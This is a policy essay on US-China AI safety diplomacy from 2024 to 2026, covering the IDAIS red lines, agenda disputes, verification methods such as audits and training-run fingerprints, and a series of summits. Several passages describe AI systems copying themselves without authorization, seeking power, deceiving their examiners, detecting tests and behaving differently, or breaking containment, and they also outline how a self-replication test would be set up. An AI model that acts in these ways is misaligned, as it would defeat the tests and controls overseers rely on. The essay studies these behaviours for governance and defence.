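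Concentration of power is missing from some discussions of AI risk even though researchers can measure it. According to UN panel figures that Ressa gave reporters, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Bengio, speaking for himself as a researcher, told Transformer that the use of AI to create monopolies or entrench politicians gets less attention than it deserves. A host could add concentration of power to a technical agenda without changing the meeting's method.

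Poorer states have the strongest complaint about who sets priorities. Participants sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's July dialogue in Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety, according to Tanner and colleagues. Capacity-building means helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and oversee AI. Most UN members are developing countries, which probably explains much of the difference. An organizer who invites mainly scientists and companies could wrongly conclude that everyone puts safety first.

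Capacity-building also matters to the competition between the blocs, so neither putting it on the agenda nor leaving it off is neutral. In the February debate, Uruguay spoke for "the Group of 77 and China" when it called for developing countries to be fairly included in AI governance. Leaving capacity-building off would exclude a subject on which China has broad support among poorer states, but Washington may see including it as a concession to Beijing.

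Poorer countries need some research on safety. Tucker and colleagues note that developers train and optimize models for only a few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Participants at a meeting could study whether safeguards that work in English fail in other languages, which is as technical as anything in the *Singapore Consensus*. Whether they make time for this depends partly on who attends.

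### Does it matter that the choice is political?

A political choice can be a good one. A two-day meeting can't cover every harm, and a disease or cyberattack that crosses borders gives rivals a stronger reason to cooperate than a problem each can handle at home. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic could kill millions has a serious argument for discussing it before biased hiring software. Critics who point out that someone chose the topic would still need to show that the danger is smaller than claimed, or that other harms deserve the time more.

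Supporters of technical meetings can also defend neutrality as a useful fiction. Pugwash benefited from the partly mythical idea that its participants represented only themselves. Ressa found that scientists from every region could agree about the evidence on AI, and that differences between nations weren't the hardest part. But she called the findings the "floor" of the panel's concern because its most contested claims needed the most negotiation. If a group presents the least its members could agree on as the view of science, it may make a danger look smaller than many of them believe it is.

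The fiction works only until people have good reason to think someone is exploiting it. American participants in Cold War exchanges could more easily claim to speak for science before the public learned about the CIA's funding. CAISSI's researchers may face a milder version of this problem if they report to the White House while their government seeks to dominate AI standards.

A governance agenda also excludes people and subjects. None of the four themes of the UN's Geneva dialogue was military AI, although the secretary-general raised autonomous weapons in his opening speech. Open political debate lets more governments speak, but it doesn't give them equal influence over companies they can't regulate and chips they can't make. Critics who want meetings to take on governance should also have to explain their choice of participants and subjects.

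Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, supports verification but doesn't promise that it would avoid these disputes, though a reliable test should give the same answer in Beijing and Washington. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that American companies and institutions largely write the standards by which they judge their own models, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" then help protect favored firms and make export controls look respectable. Like Lutnick, Dong accuses others of using safety or security as cover for something else. Dong offers no data showing that access to models follows alliances rather than risk, and doesn't examine whether Chinese safety rules also favor Chinese firms.

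Dong's article is more useful on the disputes that technical work would leave unresolved. Scientists could design tests that outsiders can repeat and records of a model's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed. But governments would still disagree about where to place red lines, where the test data should come from and which capabilities to restrain. A model might pass every test that one country designed around its own fears. Dong therefore wants rivals to design the checks jointly, but accepts that it would be "naive" to expect verification to remove politics from technology.

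Even so, checks can make the political argument more honest, because the two sides can at least argue about whether they chose the right test. Without checks, a government can dismiss a rival's safety claims as lies and never explain what evidence it would accept.

The depoliticization argument is right that setting an agenda involves political choices. Scientific method couldn't settle the British institute's decision on bias or the dispute over the UN panel's independence. The argument is weaker as a case against technical meetings, because none of these examples shows that the subjects chosen were wrong or that a broader meeting would have chosen better. It does show that organizers owe people an explanation of their choices. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish how it selects priorities, what its members disagree about and who pays for its work, and it would be fair to ask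 the same of any host.

Such openness might embarrass a government if a host named that government as the reason for leaving out export controls. The host could instead say that some participants wouldn't have come to discuss them. Washington and Beijing would learn nothing new, since their officials already know what they refuse to talk about. Most of the benefit would go to outsiders, who might otherwise assume that the scientists had considered the omitted subjects and found them unimportant.

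## Must these meetings reach verification and red lines?

Critics of technical agendas think meetings can't reduce the danger from AI without discussing red lines and verification, which would make these the most harmful subjects to leave out. Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on a set of red lines, but they had no power to bind anyone, and the red lines are still far from rules that an inspector could apply.

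### The argument, premise by premise

The case for going beyond research has four premises:

1. Catastrophic risk arises partly from competition, because developers and governments that fear losing take less care.
2. Competitors won't hold back just because a rival promises to.
3. Holding back therefore needs agreed limits, and checks that everyone keeps to them.
4. A list of research priorities supplies neither.

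The first premise has support in both blocs. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by a research center at Berkeley, contains a joint statement asking governments to "rein in reckless competition". The AI researcher Yann LeCun, however, blames recent security incidents mainly on engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Competition and engineering failures are compatible explanations, since a company in a hurry may skip ordinary precautions, but it's hard to know how many of the failures came from haste.

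The second premise holds best where restraint requires a large sacrifice. In 2024 the United States and China agreed, without inspectors, that humans should control nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much if it already didn't want a machine to control them. Companies occasionally make larger sacrifices on their own. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, points out that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million US defense contract. Still, turning down a contract is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a rival build the most powerful AI first.

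A simple model with invented numbers shows when checks would be enough. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that races alone scores 2, and one that holds back alone scores 0. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its average scores are:

- Holding back: 3*p*
- Racing: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

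Holding back is better when *p* is above one half, so an inspection that raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.8 changes the decision without any penalty. But if racing alone scores 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than the 3*p* from holding back, however much the developer trusts its rival. Checks alone would not then change the decision, and an agreement would also need a penalty of more than 1 for racing. People who expect an uncontrolled AI to harm its own maker tend to think the first game applies, while people who expect the winner to dominate the loser tend to think the second does. The third premise is therefore incomplete, because some competitors would need penalties as well as checks.

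Safety methods that are easy enough to adopt could reduce the risk without any treaty. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data may be such a method, since a developer can do it without knowing what its rivals are doing. But one developer that skips this step can release an open-weight model that nobody can recall. Companies also neglect easy precautions. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes an open letter of October 2026 that called some of the year's incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

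Governments can correct some of that neglect at home. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that American developers prepare a "national security case" before releasing an advanced system and notify a government agency of incidents. That would be governance, but it wouldn't require China's consent. Easily adopted methods and domestic laws could therefore do a lot to reduce carelessness and ordinary misuse, but they would do much less to bring about a burdensome pause that each side would accept only if the other paused too.

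The fourth premise is half right. Agreeing on research priorities doesn't set limits, but the research can provide ways to verify compliance with them, as seismologists' work did for the nuclear test ban.

Even if every premise were true, it would follow only that somebody has to negotiate limits and checks. The Singapore meetings could leave that to another forum, if one exists and governments use it.

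### Five dialogues among scientists

Scientists have tried to provide such a forum through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio works in Canada, Russell in the United States, and Yao and Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The 19 signatories of the CHAI statement recommended that governments register models above a certain capability, monitor large data centers and require independent audits. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

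They didn't define those lines until they met in Beijing on March 10–11, 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories described as a partial list:

- Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
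- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

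The other red lines depend on the one on deception, because a model that can fool its examiners could pass every other test. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organizers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm. A news report, reposted on Slashdot as *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, interpreted their presence as tacit official endorsement. Attendance is weak evidence of endorsement, and it did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

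In Venice that September, the scientists turned to institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness: an international body would bring national safety authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response).
- Safety assurance: developers would have to make a convincing case that a model is safe before deploying it, if its capabilities exceed set thresholds. Independent auditors would check the case, and monitoring would continue after release.
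- Independent research on safety and verification: governments and philanthropists would pay for ways to check what developers, and eventually other states, claim about their AI.

The Venice signatories also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from the competition over capabilities. The Singapore meetings depend on much the same separation, but the signatories evidently didn't see it as a reason to avoid verification.

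The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception and loss of control. More than 20 experts signed its statement, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. They asked for "global verifiable red lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on April 17–19, 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the meeting's subject as cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds that trigger testing and delay release. They wanted these thresholds fixed in a legal compact because they thought voluntary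 commitments were not enough.

The London statement is a retreat in one way. It asks the United States, China and other leading countries to develop their own capacity to test models and to share information about threats, but it doesn't ask any of them to let another country check its compliance. This omission may reflect urgency, since governments can protect hospitals and power grids much sooner than they can negotiate inspections.

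### Why scientists from both blocs could sign

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing dialogue, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The participants shared a fear of losing control, but the wording also made agreement easier. It left "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" undefined, so signatories could agree that a line was needed without agreeing on where it lay. Some lines rested on existing treaties, and nobody had to stop a particular project to sign.

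Because the scientists signed as individuals, they didn't have to wait for their governments to approve the text, and people with official or commercial positions could take part too. Kwok-Yan Lam, the director of Singapore's AI safety institute, signed in Beijing and Venice, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed in Venice. People who work for the host of the technical meetings have therefore endorsed a governance agenda elsewhere. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice.

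The Venice signatories could not commit their employers, such as Anthropic and the Singapore government, just as Pugwash scientists could not commit Washington or Moscow. Some Chinese participants may also have signed partly because international engagement suited Beijing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the Chinese government backed its national network of AI safety bodies mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, while economic growth remained its more immediate priority. The scientists may still have been sincere, but a shared statement is weak evidence that their governments would accept the sacrifices it requires.

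### The red-lines call and its deadline

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society took the demand for red lines to the UN General Assembly. Their Global Call urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It began with more than 200 signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but none of those companies' chief executives, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations now support it. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as a company, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not.

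The campaign left the choice of particular lines to scientists and diplomats, but offered examples such as AI control of nuclear launches and systems that people can't switch off. It also reports that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of danger, though "independently" may be too strong because the organizers helped run the workshops. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of the workshops, lists seven areas and cautions that not everyone agreed on its specific red lines. People can easily agree that cyberattacks belong on the list and still disagree about which hacking abilities a developer may release.

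The organizers had hoped that the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026 would produce a list of verifiable red lines. By the end of the year, they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments that would begin them. The United States sent only working-level officials to Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that its speaker there emphasized adoption, economic growth and liberty.

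By late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The September declaration that Singapore signed came close to one part of it by asking the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance. In November, Emmanuel Macron got governments and seven companies to support the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general was still asking for safeguards within a year on November 24. His timetable runs well past the campaign's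 deadline.

The scientists' letter of October 13 was narrower. Its roughly 400 signatories from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. In the meantime, they wanted developers to test such models under independent oversight, on computers cut off from outside networks. David Lie, one of the drafters, told BetaKit that they were worried about models breaking containment during tests (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

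The proposal has some political support. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release. But the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. The letter's narrow scope is an advantage, because inspectors can check a test computer's network connections without deciding how intelligent the model is, and companies could adopt the standard before any international body exists.

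### Making one red line usable

The Beijing line against self-replication is harder to apply. It would need a definition, a test, a threshold, an inspector and a consequence.

The Beijing statement requires both human approval and assistance for a model to copy itself or create a new system of similar or greater ability. Under a literal reading, a model crosses the line if it can install a second copy of itself on a server after its owner tells it to, because the owner approved but didn't help. The Global Call requires only authorization, so it would allow this. It might be more workable to say that a model crosses the line when it obtains its own weights, gets access to a computer nobody gave it, starts a copy there and keeps it running, all without authorization or human help.

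Self-improvement would need a separate definition because a model could accelerate AI progress without copying itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern about people misusing models with that ability.

To test for replication, evaluators could put the model in a sealed network with dummy weights and an imitation cloud service, then tell it to copy itself. They would record how far it got, since a model that completes three of the four steps is more concerning than one that completes none. If the seal failed, the model could copy itself onto outside systems. The model might also detect the test and behave differently, as some models already do.

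Then someone has to decide what success rate is too high. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3%. Even a 1% rate would produce at least one success in 300 attempts about 95% of the time, and a popular model would have far more opportunities than that. The Venice signatories therefore wanted early-warning thresholds that a model would reach before the red line itself, but regulators would still have to choose the numbers.

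National institutes are the most likely inspectors. The British and American institutes already evaluate some abilities related to AI research and development. But Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that the American center has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's. China has no equivalent central agency, and several ministries share the work. The United States and China could recognize each other's results only after agreeing on how to run the test, and they might still want to observe each other's testing.

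The consequence of crossing a red line depends on where the model is. The immediate shutdown that scientists proposed in 2023 is feasible while a company keeps the model on its own servers. Once anyone can download the weights, nobody can find every copy, so inspectors would have to test an open-weight model before release. The Beijing proposal to close foreign markets could hurt a company that depends on exports, but it would be a weak threat to a government that wanted the model for its own armed forces.

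### Ways to check a rival's promises

The Venice signatories grouped verification methods into independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. Satellites and electricity data could also reveal large undeclared data centers.

Audits are the most usable method today. An auditor can interview staff, examine records and repeat safety tests on the developer's premises, but only with permission. According to CNA, the Trump administration lifted a block on October 11, 2026 that had stopped American companies from giving Britain's institute early access to models for safety testing. If the US government can block a close ally's testers, Chinese inspectors can't expect to get access soon.

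Software records could let auditors check a training run afterward. In one version, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and deposits a digital fingerprint of each saved version. Later an inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations and checks that they lead to the next version. If the developer falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them would expose it with a probability of about 95%:

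1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This method works only for declared runs, and the inspector needs suitable computers and access to the training data. Different chips can also give slightly different results, so the parties would have to agree on how closely the versions should match. For now, these requirements make the method better suited to trials between willing laboratories than to policing a treaty.

Mechanisms built into chips could reduce the need for access. A chip might keep a signed record of how long it ran and which other chips it worked with, and an inspector could confirm that nobody had altered the record. Such records would help reveal a large training run split among several sites. But a state that controls the building can try to tamper with the chips, and many existing chips lack a suitable mechanism. The 2026 Singapore Consensus still treats trustworthy evidence from hardware as a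 research problem, so negotiators can't yet rely on such evidence.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. This is more plausible for a company that admits auditors than for a rival state that doesn't. The tools available in 2026 could support an agreement on test procedures, incident reports or isolated computers at declared sites, but probably not a ban on secret training, which is the kind of restraint most important to the argument from competition.

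### How much of this has governments' attention

Institutions have taken up the scientists' language more widely than their rules. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the first two statements. UNESCO has set up a working group on red lines. The Paris Declaration promises ways to interrupt models, which resemble the shutdown procedures in the 2023 statement, although the similarity doesn't show where the idea came from.

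Company policies appear to be a success for the Dialogues, though the Dialogues also drew on such policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that call for stronger safeguards at certain levels of danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing statement, leading companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The Venice signatories said they were building on existing voluntary commitments, including "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's term for its framework.

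Evidence that laws have adopted the Dialogues' proposals is harder to find. The Global Call cites the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI as precedents for its campaign, but it doesn't claim that either took its wording from the Dialogues. In the United States, Lee and Hedlin found no federal law specifically requiring AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't require them to report to regulators either.

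China has come closer to the scientists' concerns. Its internet regulator recently required security tests, ways to trace models, and protection against loss of control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that favors international limits on AI, quotes Xi Jinping speaking in July 2026 of the need to "forestall loss of control". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that Xi meant what safety researchers mean. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal had suggested a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgment.

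The scientists had ways to reach Chinese leaders. They presented their statements to officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the statements at three of the meetings. Drafts of the Chinese rules, or interviews with the people who wrote them, might show whether any of the scientists' proposals influenced the rules.

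## What goes wrong when meetings take on governance?

The scientists who signed the Beijing red lines committed only themselves, but officials who discuss the same subjects speak for governments, and their country can lose chips, markets or military options if they make a concession. People who want cross-bloc meetings to stay technical can cite four kinds of trouble since 2024: delegations have arrived expecting different conversations, governments have refused to sign, a very large meeting has produced little beyond generalities, and the two powers have set up rival institutions.

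### The mismatch in Geneva

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the talks made no meaningful progress.

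Other accounts agree that there was a mismatch but differ on what each side wanted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting about military uses of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and suggests that Beijing saw AI as part of its relations with Washington. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* supports this view, comparing China's approach to earlier climate talks that also helped to stabilize relations. It adds that China's science and industry ministries played supporting roles, so the delegation probably had more technical knowledge than Singer's summary implies.

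The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration. Xiao, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue.

The Americans brought a technical agenda to Geneva and it didn't help, so that meeting doesn't clearly support keeping talks technical. The two governments apparently hadn't agreed on the subject before they sent their delegations. A neutral host can reduce that risk by circulating a draft beforehand, as the organizers in Singapore did, but a foreign ministry can still send diplomats to a meeting about testing methods.

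### Chips for safety

The "chips for safety" bargain would explicitly trade looser US controls on advanced AI chips for a Chinese commitment to stronger safety measures. Singer writes that the idea was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again, though he doesn't explain why it was rejected then.

One problem with the bargain is that the two sides would deliver at different times. China could start using the chips as soon as they arrived, but Washington would need years of inspections to learn whether Chinese developers had kept their promises. If they hadn't, Washington could stop further sales but couldn't take back the models China had already trained. Beijing would run a risk too, since a new American president could restore the controls after China had changed its rules.

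The bargain could also make the danger worse. More chips would help Chinese developers build more capable models and could intensify the race the safety measures were meant to calm. And if Beijing has its own reasons to prevent an AI-assisted attack, rewarding it for doing so would encourage it to withhold other precautions until it was rewarded for those too. Chips with built-in usage monitoring would make the trade fairer, but that technology isn't ready.

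Chinese participants nevertheless keep raising export controls. A columnist for Townhall (2026) met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists, who all complained about export controls, limits on renting computing power remotely, and trade blacklists, in that order. They then asked to talk about managing risk. The columnist took this as proof that President Trump's policy was working. The meetings also suggest that Chinese experts will discuss risk without first getting a concession on chips, at least in private.

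A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times saw the same talks as one-sided. He said Washington would not compromise on the issues China cared about and wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost". If Chinese officials believe this, they may see even a purely technical American safety proposal as another way of holding China back.

### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

A government can also attend a summit and refuse to sign its statement. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security.

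The American refusal supports the case for staying technical, because asking governments for signatures at a summit gives them an occasion to refuse in public. Britain's refusal does not support that case, because Britain might have signed a narrower, more practical text on security, though the United States probably would not have.

A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, which more than 80 countries eventually supported. The United States still opposed global governance of AI, and a senior official told the summit that the administration totally rejected it. But the New Delhi text relied on voluntary initiatives, so endorsing it committed countries to little. That same month, the United States and China declined to endorse the declaration on military AI in Spain. They could accept broad principles for civilian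 AI but not a text about their armed forces, so it is hard to treat the number of signatures as a measure of success.

### A meeting for 193 governments

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and private groups. If every state had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken about 16 hours, nearly the whole two days.

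The agenda was as broad as the membership, covering the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human oversight and rights. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, added a pledge on child safety and a demand that all AI data centers run on renewable energy by 2030. The EU's representative wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

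Tanner and colleagues report what participants at a private forum said about the summer's meetings two weeks later. Several considered Geneva a partial success. Some thought it gave governments in the Global South their first real opportunity to influence AI governance, and they liked that the UN scientific panel's report had extended the conversation beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the discussion abstract and couldn't see what would come next. The General Assembly has authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

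These were anonymous opinions from a forum on AI cooperation, so they may not represent the delegates in Geneva. But the complaint about abstraction is believable, because governments that disagree about whether safety or access comes first can most easily agree on a sentence that mentions both. The benefit to poorer countries is also real, and a small meeting of scientists from the two blocs can't provide it.

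Small groups can also produce weak results. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers updated a framework under which AI companies report on how they manage risk. When the G7 leaders met in June, their texts didn't mention it. The leaders did agree on fairly specific measures to protect children online, a subject that threatened none of them.

### Two institutions, two memberships

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the clearest example of a rival institution. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. By the signing in July 2026, Beijing presented itself as a partner that would help others build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. No Western country and few African ones signed.

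The United States gathered a different group at the June summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, where it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favoring growth in AI. The State Department also invited bids for projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama. After the U.S. government held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

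Several participants in the forum worried that the two institutions would together harden the division into blocs. A country that depends on American models, or hopes for Chinese help with computing, may find it harder to support a neutral proposal. But talking about governance probably didn't cause the split. Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, and both powers were competing for partners anyway.

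Technical work has divided along similar lines. The international network of government testing institutes doesn't include China. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative at a UN agency's summit, inviting organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. So a host that kept its meeting technical would still have to decide whose tests to use.

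### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

The official US-China AI dialogue of 2026 began within trade talks, where officials routinely trade one issue for another. Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in Beijing in May, and the first session took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the lead negotiators met on September 20 at JPMorgan's headquarters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue "under" the trade mechanism and said the same round covered tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

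The delegations were better matched than in 2024 because officials responsible for trade led both. But none of the four officials is an AI specialist, and the subjects they know best are the ones most likely to be traded for concessions. Greer kept chip export controls out of the talks, but according to Stanciuc, they are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

Keeping chips off the agenda doesn't separate chip policy from AI safety if the same people handle both. Bessent is the lead American official for relations with China and helped create the AI dialogue. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the November 16 rule restricting China's access to chips. Chinese officials who want a change in chip policy can therefore ask the same person who is asking them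 to cooperate on safety.

After the leaders met at the White House in late September, Washington promised another session by November, Berkowitz reported. On November 10, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on November 19, alongside the APEC summit. The press accounts describe the leaders' meeting but no separate session of AI officials.

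The Shenzhen talks produced mostly oral results. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced on his return that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but that nobody explained what they would cover or when negotiations would start. In Shenzhen, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding on human involvement in military decisions appeared in no written statement from the talks.

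Shenzhen was still a useful test of linkage between AI talks and other disputes. Washington had tightened the chip rules three days earlier, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Beijing had an excuse to suspend cooperation on AI, but its account of the meeting promised more cooperation. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so. If she is right, linkage helped keep the AI talks going, because Beijing valued the wider relationship too much to disrupt it.

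The same dependence could end the AI talks if the relationship fails. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and the commerce ministry has said follow-up work will continue under the trade mechanism. AI also competes with easier subjects for the negotiators' time. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, thought both sides might prefer to start with farm trade, which is simpler than AI or chip controls and produces quicker results (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, about three weeks before the truce expires.

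### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The best counterexample came only six months after the failure in Geneva. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed on this red line, on perhaps the most sensitive military subject, while their dispute over chips continued. In mid-2026, the Asia Society piece still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between them.

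The commitment was narrow. It covered one decision rather than a whole technology and affected no company's products. The United States had already adopted a similar policy for its own forces in 2022. Even so, agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Negotiators who want a more demanding commitment will probably need longer.

The earlier success did not quickly lead to another. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation. CNAS notes that the leaders didn't discuss it in depth and that no further talks had followed as of early May 2026.

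The 2026 understanding on military AI covers much more than the Lima sentence does, but it is vaguer. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved" in the attack, though the machine has made most of the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Lima sentence is easier to interpret because people generally know what a decision to use nuclear weapons is.

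### Subject, breadth, timing or level

| Meeting | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Disputed between the two sides | No meaningful progress |
| Lima, November 2024 | One decision about nuclear weapons | Both presidents agreed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Broad principles | China signed, the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Broad principles and voluntary initiatives | All three endorsed |
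| UN dialogue, July 2026 | Four wide themes, 193 states | General discussion, one more session planned |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Oral understanding |

Six meetings are too few to isolate a cause, but they suggest that governance as a subject does not drive rivals away. Washington and Beijing agreed on military red lines twice, and China signed in Paris. The breadth of a meeting seems to matter more, mainly because it affects what participants can agree on. Both powers can support a broad text, as they did in New Delhi, if it commits them to almost nothing.

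Timing may explain part of this poor record. The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump returned to office, and the Geneva talks came six months before an election that ended the channel. Conditions in China have also changed since 2024. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his own company's. Chinese experts who have seen such results at home have more reason of their own to discuss the risks.

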